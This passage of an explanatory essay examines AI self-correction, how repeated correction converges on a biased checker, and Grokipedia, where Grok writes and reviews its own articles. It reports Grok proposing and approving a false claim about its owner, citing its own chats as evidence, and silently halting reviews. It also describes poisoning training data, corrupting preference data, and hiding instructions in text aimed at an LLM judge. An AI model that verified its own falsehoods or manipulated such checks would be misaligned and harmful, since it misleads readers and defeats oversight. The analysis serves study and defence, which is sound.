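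The main difficulty seems to be finding the error. *AhaPro* (2026), a benchmark built on picture puzzles, cites evidence that models correct errors better when told where they are. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) notes that models often fail to recognise their own mistakes in multi-step problems, and that self-correction can lower scores on harder benchmarks.

The models of 2023 had little training in correcting themselves. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to teach this skill. SCoRe, for example, trains a model over several rounds of answering and revising. Models trained to reason can now abandon a wrong approach partway through a problem. They do this particularly well in mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and training can reward the correct ones.

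The benefit still depends on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) points to tasks where a model can check an answer against explicit constraints or for consistency. For example, a model can easily find the error in a timetable that puts one teacher in two rooms at once. A longer review isn't always better. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) found that in small models, including some trained to reason, longer self-correction was associated with lower accuracy beyond a certain point. Harder questions may prompt longer reviews, which could explain part of that pattern.

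Rewarding correct answers gives a model practice in finding slips but does little to make it question facts it learned earlier. Slocum and colleagues suspect this is why Qwen3-32B so rarely changed its mind. Future training might reward such questioning, but they note that questioning earlier facts could remain a niche skill, useless for most tasks.

### Why consistency can protect a falsehood

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gets 418. Dividing 418 by 17 doesn't give 24, and a second attempt will probably produce the right answer, 408. The model can check its answer this way because the rest of its arithmetic is intact. But a model trained on thousands of documents about baking at 450°F has also learned false recipes, professional standards and explanations of why the high temperature improves the crust, so checking the temperature against those will give 450°F again.

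The likelihood ratio used earlier for agreeing sources also describes this difference. Suppose a correct answer passes the model's check 95% of the time and a slip passes 5% of the time. Passing then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 19. If an implanted falsehood also passes 95% of the time, passing is no evidence against that kind of error, however often the model repeats the check.

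Philosophers have long debated whether beliefs are more likely to be true because they support one another. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, points out that a well-composed novel can be more coherent than reality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* describes a related objection, that many equally coherent systems of belief may contradict each other. Slocum and colleagues tested something similar by giving models full accounts of the true and false worlds and asking which was real. Models did not reliably choose the false account when it contained an obvious error, but they were more likely to choose it when it was plausible.

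The philosopher Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement among independent witnesses could establish a story even if no single witness deserved any trust. Olsson proved that this fails under the usual definition of independence. If a witness is equally likely to make a statement whether the statement is true or false, the witness's report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying any number of such ratios still gives 1. Agreement adds evidence only if each report has at least a weak connection to the truth. The synthetic documents had no such connection, since the language model wrote them to match the false account. They also weren't independent, because they all came from the same description.

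Coherence isn't a dependable guide to truth even when sources are independent and partly reliable. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of claims is more likely to be true. They found two sets of claims where the set more likely to be true changes with the reliability of the sources. A measure based only on the claims' content ranks the two sets the same way at every level of reliability, so it must be wrong at some levels.

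Some philosophers dispute the assumptions behind these proofs. Simulations by Staffan Angere also found that greater coherence usually goes with greater probability on almost all the well-known measures of coherence. That is some reassurance about ordinary mistakes, but less about poisoning, because an attacker can write a coherent, false story.

Incoherence is more useful because a conflict between beliefs is often a good reason to revise one of them. Such a conflict can expose an arithmetic slip or an impossible law of gravity, but it doesn't show which belief to give up. For example, Qwen3-32B identified the conflict between 350°F and 450°F but kept the wrong temperature. To resolve conflicts reliably, a model needs evidence that doesn't come from the same poisoned training. It can check a calculation by running a program, but to check whether a golfer changed tours in 2022, it has to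 consult outside records, and its correction will depend on the people who keep them.

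## Grokipedia: correcting an encyclopedia by its owner's criteria

In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia in which one language model, Grok, writes the articles, checks them and decides which corrections to accept. Musk presents it as a remedy for bias in Wikipedia, whose volunteers set their own rules about which sources to trust. Grokipedia's criteria and Wikipedia's could both be biased, and a system that keeps correcting itself by biased criteria tends to end up with the same bias.

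### Musk's plan

On 21 June 2025, Musk wrote on X that xAI would use its next Grok model to "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors". xAI would then retrain on the result, because models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage", according to the full post in LatestLY. The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge" with Grok* reports that he also asked X users for "divisive facts" to train on, meaning statements that are politically incorrect but true. Most replies probably came from Musk's followers, so they would reflect what those followers think other sources suppress.

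In September 2025, the investor David Sacks, an ally of President Trump, called Wikipedia "hopelessly biased" and accused left-wing activists of fighting "reasonable corrections". Musk first announced Grokipedia in reply, according to Observador's *Elon Musk lança Grokipédia, plataforma criada com IA concorrente da Wikipédia* (2025). When it went online on 27 October, he said its goal was "the truth, the whole truth and nothing but the truth", according to Castanet's *Elon Musk launches Grokipedia to compete with online encyclopedia Wikipedia*.

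In a podcast quoted by the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), Musk said he had asked xAI to have Grok go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles, research the rest of the internet, fix mistakes and add context. It is unclear whether xAI has trained a model on the result, which was the last step in the plan.

### How Grok writes and corrects articles

In *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) compared nearly all of the 885,279 launch articles with their Wikipedia counterparts. About 56% carried a notice that they came from Wikipedia, and their text was very similar to the originals. The rest differed more and included 93% of the articles on topics that Wikipedia lists as controversial, so Grok seems to have rewritten most heavily where people disagree most.

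Articles carry the label "fact-checked by Grok", but this is a weak guarantee of accuracy. The journalist Bill Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in his own entry. Another entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name and described him as managing the Chicago White Sox. In *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Adair (2026) still argues that Wikipedia can learn from Grokipedia. Grok found details on obscure websites, whereas his Wikipedia entry had no errors but gave too little emphasis to the larger events of his career and included no criticism of his work.

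Readers can't edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest corrections, which Grok accepts or rejects. In the first few months, half of all decisions took about three minutes or less. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports an analysis by Columbia University's Tow Center, which found that by early 2026 Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions itself. Grok accepted two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

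So Grok did not approve everything it proposed. But a mistake that makes it propose a false statement could also make it approve that statement. In January 2026, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. The day before, the US government had released files that mentioned him several times.

It's hard to know what rule Grok applies. Espinosa Wang (2026), in *Musk declara guerra à Wikipédia e lança rival baseada em IA*, found no public guidelines for reviewing corrections, and *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) notes that the review process has changed repeatedly since launch.

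Grokipedia stopped reviewing suggested corrections for several months. In *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, DiResta and Robertson (2026) examined 34,519 pages with suggested corrections and found essentially no decisions after late April. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add the June stock-market listing of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. The public log had also become unreliable after an apparent mass rewrite in March, showing many accepted suggestions as rejected even when the articles seemed to include the changes. Adair reports that updates resumed in late September 2026, with many of the old flaws.

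Such errors can reach people who never visit Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis that found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, mostly from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. An answer that cites Grokipedia doesn't necessarily repeat its mistakes. But a chatbot that cites both encyclopedias may appear to have two independent sources even when Grok adapted the Grokipedia article from Wikipedia's.

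### Sources and slant

Grokipedia's articles are much longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources in total. Triedman and Mantzarlis compared the quality of these sources using ratings from Wikipedia's editors and a set of scores that combines several expert ratings of news sites.

| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia's editors call generally reliable | 12.7% | 7.7% |
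| Citations to sources they call generally unreliable | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing at least one source they have blacklisted | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to sites scoring at least 0.6 out of 1 on the separate ratings | 27.4% | 21.3% |

The first three rows favour Wikipedia because they measure how well each encyclopedia follows Wikipedia's rules. The last row is a fairer comparison, and Wikipedia still does better on it, but by a smaller margin. Neither set of ratings covers most of the citations. Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, part of the organisation behind Wikipedia, although he did this study independently.

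The evidence on academic sources is mixed. Triedman and Mantzarlis counted 19 academic sites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited domains and only two among Wikipedia's. But *Is Grokipedia Right-Leaning?* (2026) cites a finding that Grokipedia relies less on peer-reviewed work than Wikipedia does. Both could be true, since academic sites also host papers that haven't been peer-reviewed.

Grokipedia also cites conversations with Grok, and Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to them. In one conversation, a user had asked the chatbot to "dig up some dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt, and a claim from the answer ended up near the start of his entry. Grok had labeled some of the material in that answer speculative. These links make up only about one in 40,000 of Grokipedia's citations, but they are the clearest case of a checker using its own earlier output as evidence.

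A later study by Saeedeh Mohammadi and Taha Yasseri compared 17,790 pairs of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles. Grokipedia had fewer references per 1,000 words because its articles were longer, according to Digital Watch's *Grokipedia articles show selective political divergence from Wikipedia, research finds*. It also cited more right-leaning news sources than Wikipedia on religion, history, literature and art, according to Trinity College Dublin's *Grokipedia selectively drawing on more right-leaning news sources, new study*. The sample came from Wikipedia's most-edited pages, which probably include unusually many contentious subjects.

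The wording differs too. *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (2026) found largely the same stories about US politics, geopolitics and conspiracy theories in both encyclopedias, but more moralising language and more emphasis on conflict in Grokipedia.

Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, compared Grokipedia and Wikipedia biographies of up to 1,614 US politicians, using a classifier that estimates whether a sentence's author supports conservatives or liberals. Grokipedia's biography read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for 89% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats. Among politicians with a voting record in Congress, the more conservative the politician was, the more conservative the biography's author seemed, and this relationship was about twice as steep on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia.

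They conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates differences between politicians instead of favouring one party. That conclusion is incomplete, because their fitted line also shifts a politician with an exactly middling voting record to the right, by more than half the average Republican's shift. They found no sign of extra help for Musk's candidates. Republicans in races where his political group had spent heavily shifted about as much as Republicans in similar races without its money. The classifier can't reliably distinguish holding a view from describing it, so some of the difference may come from Grokipedia's fuller descriptions of politicians' positions.

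Vlahos, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, asked four language models to rate 1,394 pairs of articles about members of governments around the world. The ratings ran from −2 (strongly biased against the politician) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). The table shows the average size of the bias, ignoring its direction.

| Model acting as judge | Grokipedia | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
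| Claude | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as more biased, though the gap was small in Grok's ratings. Grokipedia tended to favour politicians from economically right-wing parties, while Wikipedia tended to favour those from socially liberal ones. Party ideology explained 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

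Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's policy because Grokipedia doesn't define it. To check whether this was unfair, they repeated some of the ratings without any definition, and 86% stayed exactly the same. This is only partly reassuring, because the models have probably read a great deal of Wikipedia and may have learned from it what a neutral article sounds like. The study also had no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings.

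### The case against Wikipedia's rules

Musk's main argument against Wikipedia is about its criterion for valid sources. In a post that Vlahos and colleagues cite, he argues that Wikipedia becomes an extension of "legacy media" propaganda because it counts those media as a valid source. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. If the approved sources were slanted, volunteers who followed the rules perfectly would reproduce the slant, and better fact-checking against the same sources would not remove it.

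There is some evidence that Wikipedia is slanted. Vlahos and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Wikipedia has a mild to moderate tendency to associate right-of-centre public figures with more negative sentiment. They also cite the argument that Wikipedia's editors are too alike, being predominantly Western, young, white and male. Their own results suggest a similar slant on social issues.

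None of this shows that the rules on sources cause the slant. Editors could be rating right-wing outlets as unreliable more often because the editors are biased or because those outlets publish more errors. Telling these explanations apart would require checking a sample of each outlet's claims against records that neither side controls. Ratings by outside experts help a little, but a critic who distrusts Wikipedia's editors may distrust those experts for the same reasons.

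Wikipedia lets people dispute its rules in public, and Koch and Posztos cite research that found less bias in articles with more revisions. Grokipedia's critics can't dispute xAI's rules on sources in the same way, because they don't know what those rules are.

### The Croatian Wikipedia

Public rules and volunteer editors are not always enough. From about 2011 to 2020, a small group of administrators controlled the Croatian-language Wikipedia and filled it with far-right narratives. The group took over the encyclopedia's governance, banned people who disagreed, and used fake accounts to make its policies look popular, according to a summary by University of Washington researchers quoted in The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's volunteers.

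*Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (2023) reports that a 2021 assessment for the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia's servers, called this "project capture". Administrators kept reversing edits and blocking accounts, but they also decided which edits counted as errors, so an editor could be blocked for removing a false claim.

The assessment partly blamed having separate Wikipedias for the closely related languages Croatian, Bosnian and Serbian. This presumably left each edition with fewer and less varied editors. Separation can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition was about the same size and faced similar pressure but did not fail in the same way.

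Intervention from outside Croatian Wikipedia eventually ended the administrators' power. The Signpost's *Croatian Wikipedia* (2021) reports that the group's leader was banned from every Wikimedia project in November 2020, through a discussion open to all of them. But it adds that, according to the assessment, this global system had clearly failed to fix the problem earlier and there was no adequate alternative.

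### Where repeated correction ends

A simple calculation shows why a captured criterion does so much damage. Suppose the true value of some quantity is 0, a model's estimate is 10, and the checker believes the value is 3. If each correction moves the estimate half of the way to the checker's value, the error falls to 6.5, then 4.75, then 3.88. It keeps approaching 3 and never gets below it. In general, the error after k rounds is

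error = c + (1 − a)^k × (e − c)

where e is the initial error, c is the checker's error, and a is the share of the remaining distance that each round covers. As k grows, the second term shrinks towards zero. Only c is left, so the starting point no longer matters.

Two other starting points show how misleading the early rounds can be:

| Round | Starts at 10 | Starts at −4 | Starts at 0, the true value |
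|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.88 | 2.13 | 2.63 |
| Limit | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The estimate that starts at −4 is nearly right after one round, so a developer who tested it then would conclude that the checker works. More rounds make that estimate worse. The estimate that starts at the true value gets worse in the first round.

This happens even if the checker only approves or rejects examples and never gives its own answer. Suppose the model generates values spread evenly from 6 below its estimate to 6 above, and the checker approves any value within 6 of its own answer of 3, which means from −3 to 9. With an estimate of 10, the model generates values from 4 to 16. Those from 4 to 9 survive, and their average is 6.5. If the model trains on the survivors and then generates values with the same spread, the next average is 4.75, as before.

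The checker in this example would approve the true value, 0, every time. The model's estimate still moves away from 0, because the filter removes more of the model's output on one side than on the other until the estimate reaches 3.

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for linear regression, a standard method of fitting a straight-line relationship to data. In each round, the model generates data, a verifier approves or rejects each item, and the model retrains on what is left. If the amount of approved data keeps growing, the model converges on the verifier's own best estimate, which the paper calls its "knowledge center". A stricter verifier speeds up the convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up.

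Early rounds of filtering can improve the model because its original estimate came from limited data and was noisy. Filtering reduces that noise but adds the verifier's bias. If the verifier is only slightly biased, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias at first, so the model improves before it levels off or gets worse. If the verifier is strongly biased, the model gets worse from the start.

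Retraining without any verifier is often bad too. In arithmetic tests, *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) trained a model on 10 million unverified examples from another model, and the new model did worse than the one that generated them. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled.

Yi and colleagues tested their theory on a model that draws handwritten digits, starting with only 500 real images. A verifier trained on 60,000 real images kept the most realistic tenth of the model's output for each digit. Over 40 rounds, the drawings improved greatly and came close in quality to those of a model trained directly on all 60,000. Without the verifier, they deteriorated badly. Verifiers trained on fewer images produced smaller gains, and sometimes the model got worse.

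A small language model that learned to summarise news also showed early gains followed by a plateau. But its verifier compared the summaries with correct ones, so the test provides little evidence about bias. Only the paper's simulation of linear regression used a verifier with a known error, and in that simulation the model settled on the verifier's answer instead of the truth. The proof also assumes that a single true answer exists, which is reasonable for a date of birth but not for a fair summary of a politician's career.

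Musk's proposal resembles this loop, with Grok as both the model and the verifier. That could be worse than a fixed verifier with a known bias, because retraining Grok would also change the verifier, and nothing inside the loop would correct a mistake Grok made in both roles. Grok's web searches bring in outside evidence, but Grok also selects which of it to accept.

### Corrupting the criterion

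An attacker who understands this would target the checker. Repeated correction removes the effect of false documents, which change e, the initial error in the formula, but it spreads the damage from a corrupted checker, which changes c. For example, adding one false relation to a medical knowledge graph would make the check approve every answer that repeats it.

Preference data is another target. It records which of two answers people or a model preferred, and developers use it to train chatbots to produce answers like the preferred ones. Someone who supplies some of these comparisons could consistently favor answers that praise a company or play down a risk. Both answers in a pair might be accurate, so checking their facts would not reveal that the choices were corrupted.

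When a language model judges text, an attacker could study what it rates highly and write text to match, or hide instructions to the model in the text. The model's owner can change its standards more easily, by editing its instructions.

A judge can also be biased without any attack. In the study by Vlahos and colleagues, Claude rated 25% of the articles neutral and DeepSeek rated 87% neutral. An encyclopedia that rewrote every article its judge considered biased would rewrite three-quarters of them with Claude as judge and about an eighth with DeepSeek. Vlahos and colleagues also cite evidence that markers of a person's identity can change an AI judge's verdict.

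### Ways to correct the checker

Using several checkers helps if their errors differ. Two checkers with errors of 3 and −2 have an average error of 0.5, so a system that moved towards their average would end up much closer to the truth than one that moved towards either checker alone. But if ten checkers all have an error of 3, their average also has an error of 3. Vlahos and colleagues chose models from different companies and countries partly for this reason, since most leading models lean left of centre. Models that learned from the same web pages may still share errors that nobody has thought to measure.

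Outside measurements help more because they move the estimate towards the truth. Suppose that after each half-way correction to the checker's 3, new measurements move the estimate a fifth of the way back to the true value, 0. The error then settles at 2 instead of 3. If they moved it half of the way back, the error would settle at 1. Even a steady supply of good data therefore doesn't fully cancel the checker's bias, so it is better to use some of that data to test the checker. This is feasible for dates and election results, but nobody can measure how much space an article should give to a controversy.

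An open revision history lets outsiders see what changed and who changed it. That history also has to be stable. In Grokipedia's log, accepted corrections later appeared as rejected. But openness isn't enough to keep an encyclopedia accurate. Wikipedia's edit histories are public, yet the capture of its Croatian edition lasted about a decade because the people who noticed the problem couldn't overrule the people causing it.

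Appeals can solve that problem only if someone else decides them. DiResta, one of the researchers who found the freeze, had earlier reported false statements in her own Grokipedia entry. She writes in *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* that Grok fixed them after about two weeks. That is a reasonable result, but the appeal went to the model that had made the mistake, and a few months later nobody could have appealed. On Wikipedia, she could have argued her case with human editors in public. Croatian editors could too, but local appeals were of little use while the administrators controlled the outcome.

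Someone also needs the power to change the criterion, and whoever has that power can make the criterion worse. Musk's company, xAI, can replace Grokipedia's rules at any time, and CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had already intervened to change Grok's answers in particular cases. Wikipedia changes its rules slowly and after public argument, which makes a bad rule harder to introduce but also harder to remove. A system could reduce the risk of bad changes by preventing the people or models that apply the criterion from rewriting it, and by publishing every change with a reason. The Croatian administrators both applied and changed the rules, and xAI controls both jobs at Grokipedia.
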